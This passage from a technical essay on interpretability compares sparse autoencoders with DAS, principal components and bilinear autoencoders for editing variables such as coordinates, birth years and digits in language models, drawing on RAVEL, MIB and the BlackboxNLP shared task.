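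Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate with every supervised method. Multi-task DAS reduces the problem. When it edits latitude, 91.4% of answers about the five other attributes stay the same, so at least 57% of longitude answers do. But two independent magnitude directions should be easier to separate than this. The overlap fits better with the mesh of reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured, where moving a city changes both coordinates at once.

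No method changed birth years reliably. Even when the laureates were in the training data and only the prompts were new, multi-task DAS changed just 12.3% of birth years as intended, and the SAE changed 1.0%. Sparse latents can't be the cause, because the supervised methods failed too. The researchers edited only the last token of the name, at layer 7 of 32 for laureates, and the exact year may not be encoded there yet. A linear classifier at that layer predicted the correct birth year for only 1% of unseen laureates. This test is strict because the classifier treats each year as a separate category, but the result agrees with the evidence that the representation of a name encodes only a rough date.

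*MIB* later repeated part of RAVEL with public SAEs and the mask method, but only for country, continent and language, so its results don't cover coordinates or years. In Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE's best scores for these three attributes were 57, 72 and 57%, compared with 64, 83 and 70% for DAS. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE scored 56, 72 and 59%, compared with 67, 85 and 70% for DAS. Half of the prompts test an attribute that should not change, so an edit that does nothing would score about 50%.

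### Why the latents fall behind

Supervision explains part of the gap. DAS can adjust 65,536 numbers to find 16 directions in Llama 3.1 8B that control the answer, whereas the SAE's directions were fixed before anyone chose the task. On the carry, supervision may explain nearly all of the gap, because the SAE is within three points of the other two mask methods. On RAVEL, the SAE was at a further disadvantage because Huang and colleagues chose its latents with a classifier for the attribute's value and did not use the model's answers after an edit.

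But supervision cannot explain the result for answer position. Like the SAE's features, principal components come from unlabelled data, and the researchers selected them with the same kind of mask. In Llama, DAS scores one point higher than principal components, and the SAE scores 16 points lower.

Reconstruction error is a better candidate there. If S is the set of selected latents, the edit in *MIB* is

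h′ = h₁ + Σ_{j in S} (z_j(h₂) − z_j(h₁))·d_j

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states from the two prompts. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays as it was in the first prompt, even if the mask selects every latent. A mask over single entries has no such limit, since selecting all of them replaces the whole hidden state. This would explain how the SAE can do worse than replacing everything. A simple control would be to replace all latents at once. If that also fails where replacing the whole hidden state succeeds, the missing information must be in the error.

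Huang and colleagues feed the SAE's reconstruction back into the model without the reconstruction error, so their edit loses any information about other attributes that the latents missed. They warn that a larger error makes the method less faithful to the model. This may be partly why edits to birth years left only 80.1% of other answers intact while almost never changing the year.

Training data could also matter. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type. *MIB* used public, general-purpose SAEs built by other groups, and these still trailed DAS, so the small training set is not the only cause. However, the training data for a general-purpose SAE may include few multiple-choice questions. If a variable matters only in such questions, giving it its own latents would do little to reduce the SAE's training loss.

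Fragmentation remains possible, but the scores give it little direct support. It should hurt the SAE more when a variable has more values, because the researcher has more latents to find and each one is active in fewer training examples. The SAE's deficit is larger for answer position, which has four values, than for the carry, which has two. But in RAVEL the SAE does relatively better on latitude, which has 122 values, than on continent, which has six. The tasks differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

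### Nonlinear methods in the shared task

If some variables lie on curves, more flexible methods might find them where DAS fails. The organisers of the BlackboxNLP interpretability workshop invited researchers to improve on *MIB*'s results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the causal variable track, with two extensions of DAS. One adds a small nonlinear network to the training, and the other adds only a function that squeezes each value into the range −1 to 1.

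In Llama 3.1 8B, both versions improved on DAS by 6 points for continent, 9 for language and 14 or 15 for country. The version with the network reached 94% on the position of the right answer in the colour questions, three points above DAS. Only the simpler version was tested on the carry, and it tied with DAS at 65%. This does not support the idea that the carry is present but needs a nonlinear method, although one attempt is not enough to rule it out.

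The gains do not show that these variables lie on curves, because they may come from a better search. The version with the network uses the network only during training, so the final edit may still act on an ordinary linear subspace. Arad and colleagues also warn that very expressive methods can produce variables that the model does not contain, and they call for further checks that the methods find what the model uses.

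### Latents that can respond to a whole circle

Unsupervised methods can allow for curves too. An ordinary latent starts from a reading of one direction, and adding two such readings only gives a reading of a third direction:

u·h + v·h = (u + v)·h

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, multiply readings instead. Each of their latents has the activation

z = (l·h)(r·h)

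where l and r are two learned directions. Sums of such products can describe circles, ellipsoids and other curved shapes. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build these sums into the latents themselves.

The tens digit shows what this allows. If u and v are perpendicular directions of length one that span the plane of a digit circle with radius r, then

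(u·h)² + (v·h)² = r²

for all ten digits. One latent can therefore respond to the whole circle, where an SAE would need ten latents for the separate values. Its activation shows only that a tens digit is present. To find out which digit it is, a researcher has to look at the hidden state's position in the plane of u and v, which the latent's weights provide.

If the circle is centred on zero, a different combination, (u·h)² − (v·h)², varies around the circle but takes the same value at opposite points, so it would not distinguish the 7 in 375 from the 2 in 325. If the circle is off-centre, products with the shared component can distinguish opposite digits.

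A bilinear autoencoder learns to rebuild the products of all pairs of entries in the hidden state instead of the entries themselves. With 4,096 entries there are almost 17 million such products, but training can compute the total error without listing them. A hidden state h and its negative −h give the same products, so the method loses the overall sign.

So far, the evidence on numbers is mostly pictures. Dooms and Gauderis show a subspace, taken directly from an autoencoder's weights, in which the first digits of years form an off-centre circle. Dooms and colleagues show a latent in Qwen 3.5 that responds selectively to years, but they describe its shape as several overlapping linear subspaces. They chose this example by hand and leave to future work tests that remove such features from the model. They also report that latents built from sums of products lower the reconstruction error in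 language models. Autoencoders with different assumptions about shape recover the same subspace but learn different latents, which makes the subspace a more reliable unit than any single latent.

Researchers could test these subspaces with the same edits as DAS, since a bilinear latent's weights provide a set of directions to replace. The calendar and clock questions of Feucht and colleagues would suit this test. DAS can already change the starting weekday, month or hour (7, 12 and 24 values) in Llama 3.1 8B, so the model is known to represent these variables. Researchers could edit all three using SAE latents, principal components and bilinear subspaces. If fragmentation makes edits less effective, SAE edits should do increasingly worse than principal-component edits as the number of values rises, even at layers where replacing all latents at once works.
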